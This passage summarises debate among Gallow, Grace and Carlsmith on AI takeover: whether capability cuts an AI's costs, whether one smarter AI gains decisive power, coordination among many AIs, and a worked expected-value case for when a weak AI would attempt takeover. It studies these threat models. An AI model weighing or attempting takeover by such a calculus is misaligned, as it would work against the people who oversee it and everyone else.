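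Gallow objects to the claim that costs must fall as intelligence rises. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so to assume that an AI's costs are low is to assume something about its desires. The objection holds for scruples and for time the AI would prefer to spend on something else. But a more capable AI could probably win with fewer machines and less risk, which would be an improvement under most goals.

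Whether AI systems will become so capable is a separate question. Grace argues that people get most of their power from society, not from their own intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day fetching a pot of water, while an ordinary person today can order drinks from across the ocean. Even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it, the Manhattan Project needed its huge workforce for several years. So an AI somewhat smarter than any human would not automatically have better weapons than everyone else. She grants that a large number of AI systems might have better weapons, and that they could be better than people at sharing information and working together.

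But if many systems have to act together, takeover becomes harder for each to assess. They may have different goals, and each can expect only part of the power gained. Carlsmith says the classic arguments pay much less attention to this case than to a single AI that can take over alone.

He also thinks that people should care about the incentives of AI systems that are too weak to win easily, because these systems could help with research on controlling stronger ones. Fairly small differences in incentives may change their decisions. If an AI values a share of the future in proportion to its size, has a 3% chance of taking everything and gets nothing if it fails, it would attempt takeover when its best alternative is a sure 1% of the future, but not when the alternative is a sure 4%. With a 99% chance of success, it would attempt takeover in either case.
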